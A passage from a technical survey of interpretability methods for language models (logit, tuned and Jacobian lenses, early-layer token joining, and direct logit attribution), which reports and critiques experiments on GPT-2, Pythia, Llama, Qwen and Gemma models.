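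Training on the model's own output also limits how far the tuned lens can learn facts that play no part in the model's predictions. Suppose a model wrongly completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", although its stream contains some trace of "Canberra" that no later block uses. A classifier trained on correct answers could learn to use that trace to predict "Canberra". The same prediction would increase the tuned lens's loss, because the model's output ranks "Sydney" first.

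Training the tuned lens to match the model's final predictions doesn't stop it from learning shortcuts to them. If texts about spiders and legs usually make the model output "eight", the lens's affine map A_ℓ can learn to turn signals for "spider" and "legs" into "eight", even at a layer where the model has not yet retrieved the number. These shortcuts can't be very elaborate, because the map is affine and takes input from only one position. But an answer that appears early in a tuned-lens readout may still be the lens's extrapolation.

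### What the tuned lens gains in small models

Belrose and colleagues tested their lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM models and report much lower perplexity than the logit lens for all of them. In BLOOM-560M, this held whether or not the lens kept the last block. In the Pythia family, the perplexity curves also varied less between separately trained models, which makes comparisons across sizes safer. GPT-2's validation text is not public, so the researchers fitted the GPT-2 lenses on a different collection, the Pile, which introduces a small mismatch.

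The learned maps also give more direct evidence of drift. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues applied the map trained for one layer to other layers. The loss rose only a little for neighbouring layers. The increase had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the covariance similarity of the two layers, so maps tended to transfer worse between layers with less similar covariances.

An appendix on Pythia-160M, listed under its older name Pythia 125M, gives a reason for caution. It decodes the model's weight matrices instead of its states, then uses word embeddings from a separate model to score how similar in meaning the top tokens are. As a control, it repeats this with randomly shuffled matrices.

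| Matrix in Pythia-160M | Logit lens, real | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real | Tuned lens, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output rows | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Feed-forward input columns | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| Attention output-value (right singular vectors) | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.116 |

The tuned lens raises the scores of shuffled matrices as well as real ones. For the feed-forward output rows, the real matrix scores about 0.01 higher than the shuffled one under either lens. The paper says this gap is consistently larger with the tuned lens, but in its figures the gap is larger for five of the eight matrix types tested and smaller for the other three. A tuned lens can evidently turn meaningless vectors into lists of related words. If it decodes an early layer as "bread, soup, rice", that list needs to be compared with the lists it produces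 from shuffled or unrelated states before it counts as evidence for a food category.

A second appendix describes using the lenses to edit models. The stored value vectors of the feed-forward modules were decoded into tokens, the tokens were rated for toxicity, and the most toxic vectors were switched off. In OPT-125M, switching off the top 20 reduced the share of toxic continuations from 0.50 to 0.43 when the vectors were chosen with the logit lens, and to 0.39 with the tuned lens. Perplexity hardly changed. In four other small models, including GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, neither lens produced a significant reduction.

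The 0.43 also shows that the logit lens has some use on OPT. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares lens readouts before and after fine-tuning to find hidden triggers, says earlier work showed that the logit lens fails entirely on OPT and BLOOM. That claim is too strong for OPT's weights, though it may be fair for many of its intermediate states.

### Causal tests of the tuned lens

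Low perplexity doesn't show that the tuned lens and the model rely on the same information. Belrose and colleagues tested this by erasing directions from the stream. To erase a direction, they replaced the stream's component along it with that component's average over a dataset. The influence of a direction v on a function f, which can be the lens or the rest of the model, is how far the output moves:

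σ(v; f) = E[KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))]

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" first searched for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then repeatedly for the most influential direction perpendicular to those already found. It then erased each direction from the model's own residual stream, at all positions at once, and ran the remaining blocks. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little influence on the model.

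A second experiment checked whether the lens's output and the model's output also change in the same way. At each layer of Pythia-160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the values along the ten directions that most influenced the lens with values from another, randomly chosen text. They compared the change in the lens's log probabilities with the change in the model's, using a cosine similarity that gives rare tokens little weight. Agreement was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

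These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends mainly on signals the model doesn't use. But the correlation of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks, because erasing a direction along which the stream varies widely changes the state a great deal, and this would affect almost any function of the state. The paper reports no such correlation for the logit lens, so we don't know how much of it comes from the learned maps. The result is also for layer 18, three quarters of the way up the model, whereas the early-layer readouts need support most, and the second experiment found the weakest agreement there.

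The search also only checks whether directions that matter to the lens matter to the model, so it would miss a direction that the model uses and the lens does not. Even the least influential directions in the test changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. Neither experiment tests a particular word. If the tuned lens decodes "food" at layer 4, showing that later blocks respond to "food" requires editing that direction.

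### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) object to the tuned lens's training target. They tested mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model than any discussed here. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, they found that the tuned lens tends to decode the final answer instead of that step. They consider it less useful than even the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps.

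Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures the effect of a state instead of learning to predict an output. A change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining blocks and shifts the final state at that position and, through attention, at later positions. For a very small change, the shift is a linear function of the change, and the Jacobian is the matrix of that function. In GPT-2 small it has 768 rows and 768 columns. The entry in row i and column j gives the shift in coordinate i of the final state per unit of change in coordinate j at layer ℓ.

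This matrix differs from one text to another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 prompts, over all source positions t, and over all target positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity, this is the logit lens.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers nudge a "spider" direction in four texts. The score of the word "spider" at the current or a later position rises by 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The score of "eight" rises by 2 in a text that asks about a spider's legs, falls by 2 in a text that asks about a different number, and doesn't change in the other two. The average effect is 0.5 on "spider" and 0 on "eight", so the J-lens decodes the direction as "spider", even though its largest effect in any single text was on "eight".

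The tuned lens estimates which token the model will output next, while the J-lens estimates which words a state tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognize dangerous requests, states that the lens's output is not a next-token prediction. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens returned "orange" over a range of layers and switched to "edly", the rest of the word, only in the last few layers.

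*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4b-pt, an open model with 34 layers and about 4 billion parameters. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives possible next words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" in later layers. In this single example, the J-lens shows the topic of the prompt at layers where the logit lens shows possible next words.

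The J-lens corrects for drift, but not for a constant that the later blocks add. A constant has a derivative of zero, so it leaves no trace in J_ℓ. A linear approximation of the final state at the same position would be

h_final ≈ J_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ, where c_ℓ = E[h_final] − J_ℓ E[h_ℓ]

and the J-lens drops c_ℓ. In the example where later blocks always add (3, 0), J_ℓ is the identity, and the J-lens ranks "the" above "cat" just as the logit lens does. The tuned lens can learn the missing vector as b_ℓ. How much this omission matters depends on how large c_ℓ is in a given model.

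### The J-lens on GPT-2

The GPT-2 ranks reported earlier for the logit lens come from a blog post mainly about the J-lens. On the same test, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and, by the post's count, at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The exception is the lowest layer of GPT-2 medium, but the printed ranks there, 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, also put the J-lens slightly behind.

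The post also measured how much the shift b helps each lens. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, the shift's fixed contribution to a token's logit had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. The lowest layer of GPT-2 small, which the post calls layer 0, is probably the state after the first block, or layer 1 in the numbering used here. Subtracting the shift's contribution changed the ranks at that layer as follows.

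| Median rank of the model's top token | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| With the shift | 43 | 2,759 |
| Without the shift | 910 | 40,992 |

A readout of pure noise would put the answer near rank 25,000 on average, the middle of the vocabulary. The J-lens readout puts it at 40,992, which is worse than noise because the readout pushes the model's likely answers down. This consistent error suggests that something favours the wrong tokens in every text. A dropped constant c_ℓ or GPT-2's dimensions with very large values could cause it, but the post's tests don't distinguish between them.

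The experiment is small, and its author is inexperienced. The first fit used 30 text sequences, while Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts. A second fit with 150 sequences gave much the same result, so too little data is probably not the main cause of it. The author also checked that the J-lens with an identity matrix reproduces the logit lens exactly, and that the computed derivatives match the effects of actual small changes to within about one part in a million.

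Those checks cover the derivatives but not the choice of positions to average over, which had a large effect. A setting called "skip_first", which presumably leaves the first positions of each text out of the average, improved the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937 when set to 16 and to 408 when set to 32. The J-lens still lost at every layer, but since this one setting changed its rank twentyfold, it may not have reached its best value. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of fitted lenses for a larger model, describes four wrong attempts at fitting that all gave plausible readouts, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors.

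This test may not suit the J-lens, because it checks for the model's next token, which is what the logit lens is meant to recover. In ordinary text that token is often a comma or "the", which is weak evidence of what a state disposes the model to discuss. The post's results show how easily common tokens win. With only the largest 1% of entries in J_ℓ kept, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler. The entries that were left traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

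The post also reports a fairer test, which scored the next five tokens at a late layer of GPT-2 small. The J-lens lost by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. In GPT-2 medium it lost by 5 to 7 nats, with a wider gap for tokens further ahead than for the nearest one. A gap of 8 nats is hard to explain by a difference in aims. GPT-2 small's own perplexity of 19.4 on human-written text, reported earlier, corresponds to a loss of about 3 nats for the next token. An intermediate readout should not do better than that on average, so the J-lens's loss was probably above 11 nats. Spreading the probability evenly over the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the J-lens must have concentrated probability on the wrong tokens. Useful words could still be near the top of its list, because log loss penalizes misplaced confidence more than a ranking does, but the post gives no evidence of them.

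### Results from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters

Results differ in somewhat larger models. *JLence*, a code repository that reimplements the J-lens, tests it on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Between layers 7 and 13 of about 28, the J-lens ranks "Paris" between 2nd and 4th. The logit lens ranks it between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle of the network, and the word stays hard to find with that lens until about layer 22. Gemma-2-2b shows a similar but weaker effect. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter about a 0.8-billion-parameter model, uses a French prompt that asks which season follows summer. The J-lens puts the English words "season" and "summer" near the top, while the logit lens ranks them 999th or worse.

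"Paris" is the model's own next token in that prompt, so the J-lens won on nearly the same measure that it lost on with GPT-2. The results therefore depend on the kind of prompt as well as the measure. *JLence* also checks how often each lens's top token matches the model's. On this measure, the logit lens ties with or beats the J-lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same model on which the J-lens looks much better for a question with a factual answer. The J-lens moves ahead only in Qwen2.5-7B, where it matches 11% of the time at layer 19, against 3% for the logit lens.

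The Eiffel Tower is so closely associated with Paris that the word could rank highly even if the model hadn't worked out the country. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) use better controls on Gemma-3-4B-it. They ask for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas, and look for the state at the city's own position. Across the 25 questions the model answers correctly, the median layer at which the state enters the top five tokens is 7 for the J-lens and 22 for the logit lens. A wrong state taken from another question never enters either lens's top five.

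| Model | What the lens looks for | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Model's top token, lowest layer | Rank 43 | Rank 2,759 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Paris", middle layers | Rank 173 to 7,962 | Rank 2 to 4 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "Paris", middle layers | Rank 5,000 to 192,000 | Rank about 89 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | State, at the city's position | Top five from layer 22 | Top five from layer 7 |

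The first row differs from the others most obviously in model size, but also in architecture, training data and how carefully the lens was fitted. For example, GPT-2's final normalization includes the shift that favours common tokens, while the Qwen and Gemma models use a simpler version without it. Zahedi and colleagues mention a published J-lens for GPT-2. Running it on the Qwen and Gemma questions that GPT-2 can answer would show whether the failure comes from the model or from the blog post's fit.

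Zahedi and colleagues also edited the stream to test whether the model uses the state name that can be read from it. At the Dallas position, they removed the component along the J-lens direction for "Texas" and added one along the direction for "California". After such swaps, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with 38% when they used the logit lens's directions. "Texas" is also readable for a few layers at the last position of the prompt, but the same edit there worked in at most 8% of pairs, which shows that a word can be equally readable at two positions while the model uses it at only one.

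The logit lens worked better for a different kind of edit, in which Zahedi and colleagues made the model output a chosen word by adding that word's direction at the last position. The logit lens's direction succeeded for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while the J-lens's did so only from layers 22 to 30. This contradicts Barez and colleagues, who describe the logit lens as largely useless for interventions. A small trial on Gemma-3-1B, a small model, showed the same pattern. Swaps succeeded in 90% of cases with the J-lens and 23% with the logit lens, but for setting the output, the logit lens worked from layer 6 of 26 and the J-lens only from layer 21.

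The J-lens also works less well for words with several meanings. In Gemma-3-4B-it, it ranks a country's name first or second at the name's own position from layer 1 onwards. Words in an antonym task and a translation task typically rank about 200th at their own positions at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.71 in the two tasks. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts. A word like "bat" or "date" may therefore be missing from an early J-lens readout even when its category is present in the residual stream.

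## What early layers hold about the current token and the next one

An early readout may miss a word because the readout is poor, or because the model has not yet computed anything that indicates the word. A better readout can help only in the first case. In the second case, the architecture limits what the residual stream can contain after zero, one or two blocks. These limits are clearest in very small models.

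### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, start with a model that has no blocks at all. It looks up the current token's embedding and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix:

z = W_U W_E x

Here x has a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token, and W_E is the embedding matrix. The product W_U W_E is a table with one score for each pair of current and next token. These scores don't depend on earlier text, so training can at best make them the logarithms of bigram probabilities (the probability of each next token given only the current one). If "Obama" follows "Barack" 90% of the time and "the" follows it 0.1% of the time, the two scores should differ by ln 900 = 6.8.

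With GPT-2's vocabulary, a full bigram table would have about 2.5 billion entries. Separate embedding and unembedding matrices of GPT-2 small's size would contain only 77 million numbers in total, so even the bigram table they encode would be an approximation.

The same product appears in every deeper model, because the residual stream also carries the embedding to the output. In these models, the product often represents token pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack Obama", while other parts of the model handle more regular patterns. Elhage and colleagues therefore point out that the unembedding matrix should not be the inverse of the embedding matrix, despite its name.

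A model that can represent a bigram table doesn't always learn one. *Attention with Markov* trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Single-layer models often got stuck predicting symbols by their overall frequencies, while deeper models reliably learned how likely each symbol was to follow another.

One layer of attention lets earlier tokens contribute. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues have no feed-forward modules, and their equations leave out normalization. The logits at position t are then

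z_t = W_U e_t + Σ_h Σ_{j≤t} A^h_tj W_U W^h e_j

where e_j is the embedding of the token at position j, A^h_tj is the attention weight of head h, and W^h is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies. The first term is the bigram table. Every other term involves three tokens. The current token and an earlier one determine the attention weight, and the earlier one determines which next tokens gain. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, since other words can come between the first two tokens.

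This division of labour causes errors. Suppose a head that attends to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" by 2, to help predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It does so whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" e² (about 7.4) times as likely relative to unaffected tokens. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

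By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied tokens, meaning that they raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. A word that has already appeared in a text can therefore score higher in a readout after a single block. Describing attention heads with skip-trigrams is still a simplification, because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the other tokens the head could attend to.

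The one-layer TinyStories model also has a feed-forward module, but a skip-trigram could produce its continuation about Alice, who was so tired that she "went to bed". When "tired" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "to", "bed" is a likely next token.

A feed-forward module can combine the gathered tokens nonlinearly, so layer 1 of GPT-2 can contain three-way interactions that the toy models lack. But layer 1 can't contain anything that earlier positions had to compute first. In "The cat ate the", the first block can bring "cat" and "ate" to the last position only as separate entries from the embedding table. A vector for "ate" that includes the cat as the eater first exists at layer 1, so it can't reach the final "the" before layer 2. Induction heads, which continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text, similarly depend on an earlier layer's output, and Elhage and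 colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers.

### The first block in GPT-2

GPT-2's readout returns the current token at layer 0 and usually stops doing so after the first block. A possible reason is that GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, which makes the direct path predict a repeat of each token. The blocks then have to cancel that prediction and supply the bigram information that an untied model could keep in the direct path, and the first block is the earliest that can do both.

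On this account, the first feed-forward module acts as a second embedding. Given a vector that identifies "Barack", it adds one that favours "Obama". This description is exact for Pythia. Its blocks run attention and the feed-forward module in parallel, so the first feed-forward module depends only on the current token, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Adding the module's output to the embedding therefore gives one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary.

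In GPT-2, the feed-forward module also receives the information attention has gathered. The embedding matrix, which stores one vector per token, has 38.6 million weights. The feed-forward module has only 4.7 million, too few to store an unrelated new vector for every token, so it would have to treat similar tokens in similar ways.

Some causal evidence for a second embedding comes from Llama2-7B, a much larger model with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary one-token words into two tokens, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and ran both versions through the model. They then used cosine similarity to compare the two states near the end of the stack.

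At the second piece, the first block's output contained no usable information about the first piece. Yet zeroing the first feed-forward module's output there did about as much damage as zeroing the second block's feed-forward output, which lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. So later blocks depend on something the first module does to the single token. This supports the idea that Llama2-7B forms a second embedding, but the experiment doesn't show that the new vector encodes likely next tokens.

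Tying is a less convincing explanation, since the logit lens keeps returning the input token in OPT-125M, which is also tied. A tied model has to remove the prediction of a repeat before the last layer, but evidently not in the first block. The shortage of remaining blocks that *interpreting GPT* pointed out applies equally to OPT, so it can't explain the difference either.

A direct test would be to run the same token after many different texts in GPT-2 small and measure how much its layer 1 state changes. If the first block mainly performs a second lookup, the state should change little. There is some reason to expect a larger change, since Busigin and Pinter report that a 2025 analysis of GPT-2's weights by Kamoda and colleagues found structure in the first attention layer that supports joining word pieces.

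### A token's rank and its identity

The residual stream can still encode the current token when the logit lens no longer ranks that token first. Suppose the first block replaced the vector for "Barack" with a mixture of the vectors for tokens likely to follow it. The logit lens would no longer return "Barack". But if every token in the vocabulary had a different mixture, a classifier could still identify the current token every time.

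*interpreting GPT* considers a similar idea, in which the stream stores "plasma" as the kind of word that comes after "plasma", but gives two reasons to doubt it. Each layer would have to learn the mapping separately, and the earliest readouts are nonsense about as often as they are simple guesses about the next word. The first objection is weak, because later blocks don't need to convert the state back into the original embedding. A head can learn to respond to whatever direction marks "plasma" at its own layer. The second objection is stronger, although some of the nonsense may come from the logit lens itself.

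A probe trained to predict the current token tests for its identity more directly than a rank does. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At every layer, they used separate probes to predict the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens. They trained the probes on a sample of 428,000 tokens.

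In Llama-2-7b, the probes' accuracy on unseen text declined gradually across the layers for the current and previous tokens, and rose for the next token. nostalgebraist had expected a similar gradual change in GPT-2 XL but did not find it with the logit lens. The two results don't contradict each other, because both the models and the readouts differ. But they show that a sudden drop in a token's rank is poor evidence that the model has discarded the token.

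### Joining pieces into words

At the last token of a multi-token word, however, the accuracy of Feucht and colleagues' probes for the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a related meaning. Early layers have to join such pieces before the model can use the word, a process known as detokenization.

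The clearest evidence from small models comes from pairs of whole words. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", using only a few neurons (hidden units of the feed-forward modules). A neuron that detects "social security" has to respond to "security" when it follows "social", but not to "security" after another word or to another word after "social".

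A single neuron can detect a compound such as "social security" by using a negative bias, a constant added to its input. Suppose attention has brought a signal of strength 1 for "social" to the position of "security", which adds its own signal of 1. With a bias of −1.5, the neuron's total input is 0.5 for the full compound and −0.5 for either word alone, so only the compound activates it strongly. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons in the early layers tend to have large input weights and large negative biases, as this mechanism requires.

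Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from these near misses, but in wider text they also responded to many different unrelated phrases. For example, neuron 111 in the second block of Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the study, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest responses came at the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

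A group of neurons that each respond to many token pairs can still identify one compound. Suppose each of three neurons responds to a hundred different pairs, but only "social security" activates all three. Their sum is then highest for that pair. Gurnee and colleagues added up three real neurons from one layer, and the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Only one pair of tokens can end at a given position, so the pairs that share a neuron never interfere with each other there.

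The probes needed a similar number of neurons for compounds across model sizes, which suggests that even the smallest Pythia models represent common compounds in much the same way as the larger ones. But these results are correlations, since the study did not switch off the compound neurons to test whether the model still processed "social security" correctly. Applying the result to word fragments also requires assuming that models join "prime" and "factors" in the same way as "po" and "or".

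Busigin and Pinter ran a causal test on word fragments in Llama2-7B. They paired split words that shared their second piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The model reconstructed "poor" well and "error" badly. They then copied one module's output at the second piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how far the late-layer state moved towards "poor". Copying the second block's attention output moved it 53% of the way, more than copying any other single module's output. In ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same edit moved it only 6% of the way.

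In pairs that shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output had almost no effect. The second block's feed-forward output now covered 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the feed-forward module combines it with the second piece.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) examines when a word split into several tokens becomes readable as a whole from the model's hidden state. It covers four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and mainly reports results for Llama2-7B. For words that also exist as a single token, the researchers compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input embeddings and checked whether the whole word was the closest match. Other words have no embedding of their own, so the researchers inserted the state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word.

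| Words tested in Llama2-7B | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| One-token words, artificially split | Over 80%, layer 15 | 93.2% |
| One-token words with a typo | About 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Words that normally take several tokens | 64%, layers 5 to 7 | 77.4% |

The model never repeated the remaining 22.6% of the longer words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these may be missing from the model's inner lexicon, their term for the set of words it can recognize from pieces. The words may instead be hard to repeat from one vector.

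The third row also changes how to interpret token erasure. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces when it forms the word. However, to repeat a long word, Llama2-7B has to produce all of its pieces again from the state at the last piece. A linear probe may fail to recover "astern" from a state that the model can still use to produce "northeastern". The two studies didn't test the same states, but together they suggest that the pieces become harder to decode separately while the model keeps enough information to reproduce them.

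Erasure is also an unreliable sign that a sequence is a word. Feucht and colleagues used it to extract word-like sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles. In Llama-2-7b, about 45% of the extracted sequences were multi-token words or names, but the method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. In Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the extracted sequences were words or names.

Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward modules retrieve a stored vector for the whole word. When they removed the updates whose readout matched the word, which affected about 5% of layers, recovery fell from 85% to 18%. That test is partly circular, since removing vectors that point towards a word's embedding will almost always lower the word's rank. Their second test, which avoids this problem, split country names in two and asked Llama2-7B for the capital. The model answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy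 fell to 74% when they removed random updates and to 41% when they removed the matching ones.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the second feed-forward module doesn't retrieve a stored word, because scaling its output up and down changed the result smoothly, with no threshold. But they scaled the output after the module had produced it. A vector retrieved from a list would probably also have a smooth effect when scaled, so the experiment doesn't show whether the module retrieves a stored word.

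How deep this process runs in GPT-2 small is uncertain. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models and found that joining takes 1 to 5 layers with rotary positions, which Pythia uses, and 5 to 10 layers with learned absolute positions, which GPT-2 uses. They also report that joining takes place mostly in the first 6% to 30% of layers. GPT-2 small can't fit both ranges, because five of its 12 layers are 42% of its depth. It must either join pieces in fewer than five layers or do much of the joining after the first 30% of its layers.

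### Common words in early readouts

If an early state contains little about its context, a readout should return common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured this with the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They cut English Wikipedia passages at random word boundaries and recorded the top token at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. GPT2-XL is the smallest of these, so the study doesn't cover models the size of GPT-2 small.

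In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top tokens were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was outside the hundred most common, the prediction changed almost every time. The other three models showed a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models first predict from overall word frequencies and then refine the prediction using context.

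Cutting the passages at word boundaries probably raises the share of common words in the early readouts, because it leaves out positions inside words. At those positions, the current token alone, such as the fragment "aut", points to rare continuations. The final predictions come from the same passages, so the contrast between early and late layers remains.

The logit lens gives the opposite result, with top tokens in early layers coming mostly from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early layers. Their explanation is supported by the fact that picking at random from about 50,000 tokens would also give a token outside the top thousand 98% of the time. But the logit lens's failure doesn't show that the other lens reveals guesses made by the model.

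In one test for bias, the tuned lens's average probability for each token closely matched the model's final average, even in early layers. The lens therefore doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. However, its training pushes these averages together whatever the hidden state contains. If the state contained no information, the best the lens could do would be to output the average distribution for every text. The ten most common tokens would then have only about a third of the probability, but the most common token would rank first every time. A lens that passes this test can therefore rank common words first far more often than the model predicts them.

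For the second test, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, which makes it less likely that it had ranked first only because it dominated the training loss. But the other common tokens kept their full weight, and if common tokens share a direction, as the frequency effect of GPT-2's shift b suggests, training the lens on them would also raise the probability it gives "the". Reducing the weight of all ten common tokens would have been a stronger test.

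Gupta and colleagues also argue that a biased lens would favour common words at every layer, while theirs does so only in early layers. This difference is good evidence that early states contain less usable information about the next token. It doesn't show that the model itself has predicted "the", because the lens's training also rewards predictions based on word frequency when a state is uninformative. Their experiments that transfer states between prompts test multiple-choice answers, not the early common words.

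The model's early states therefore probably do lack context, but the common word ranked first may come largely from the lens. Attributing that word to the model would require a causal edit.

The early predictions are probably not based on token frequency alone either. When the early prediction is one of the ten common tokens, it matches the last layer's prediction about 20% of the time. Together these tokens make up 33% of final predictions, so if they were equally frequent, always guessing the same one would be right only about 3% of the time. Even a token three times as common would match only 10% of the time. The higher match rate suggests that the lens also recovers something about the current token or its neighbours, as a bigram table would.

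Dividing each token's probability by its average over all texts would make this information easier to see. Suppose that after "peanut", the lens gives "the" a probability of 0.04 and "butter" 0.03, while their averages are 0.05 and 0.0001. The plain readout ranks "the" first even though it is less likely than usual. Ranking by the ratio would put "butter" far ahead, because it is 300 times as likely as usual.

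## How attention and feed-forward updates change the prediction

A readout of layer 5 combines the contribution of block 5 with those of the embedding and the first four blocks. Researchers therefore decode each contribution separately to find which part of the model raised "food" above "mouse". This works because the final state is the sum of these contributions, and the step from that state to the logits is almost linear.

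### Direct logit attribution

What an attention module adds is itself a sum over its heads. Each head's 64 numbers pass through that head's own part of the mixing matrix, which turns them into a vector of 768 numbers. In GPT-2 small, the final state at a position is then

h_12 = e + Σ_i a_i + Σ_ℓ f_ℓ

Here e is the layer 0 vector, a_i is the vector from head i, and f_ℓ is the output of the feed-forward module in block ℓ. With 144 heads and 12 feed-forward modules, the sum has 157 terms. Each attention module also adds a constant vector that doesn't come from any single head.

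The final normalization can be applied to this sum almost term by term. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each term can have its own mean subtracted separately. Only the standard deviation s depends on all the terms together. If s is computed from the complete state and then held fixed, the logit of token v splits exactly:

z_v = u_v · b + Σ_c u_v · (γ ⊙ (c − m_c)) / s

The sum runs over every term c, m_c is the mean of that term's coordinates, and γ and b are the learned scale and shift. This calculation is called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, describes it as an extension of the logit lens and applies it to individual feed-forward neurons. Studies often apply it to the difference between two logits.

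A small example shows how one update can raise a whole group of words. Suppose a model has width 2 and no normalization, and the unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "cat", (2, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "bread". After "The vet fed the", the components add these invented vectors:

| Component | Vector added | "cat" | "dog" | "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
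| Attention head, block 1 | (0.5, 0) | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Feed-forward module, block 1 | (1.5, 0) | +3 | +3 | −1.5 |
| Attention head, block 2 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Final logit | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 2 | −1.5 |

"Cat" and "dog" share a large first coordinate, so adding to that coordinate raises the scores of both. The feed-forward module multiplies the odds of each animal over "bread" by e^4.5, or about 90, but leaves the odds between "cat" and "dog" unchanged. The last attention head then separates the two animals.

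Real predictions rarely depend on so few components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measured how much individual components contributed to the difference between two candidate labels in a 36-layer Qwen model, which is much deeper than GPT-2 small. Fourteen heads accounted for half of the direct effect, but reaching 80% took 46.

### What the attribution misses

Holding s fixed can attribute part of a logit to a component that has no effect on it. Suppose all the other components add up to a vector x, and one more adds x/2. The final state is 1.5x, so with s fixed, that last component is assigned a third of every logit, leaving aside the shift b. But removing it would leave x, which normalizes to the same vector as 1.5x, so no logit would change.

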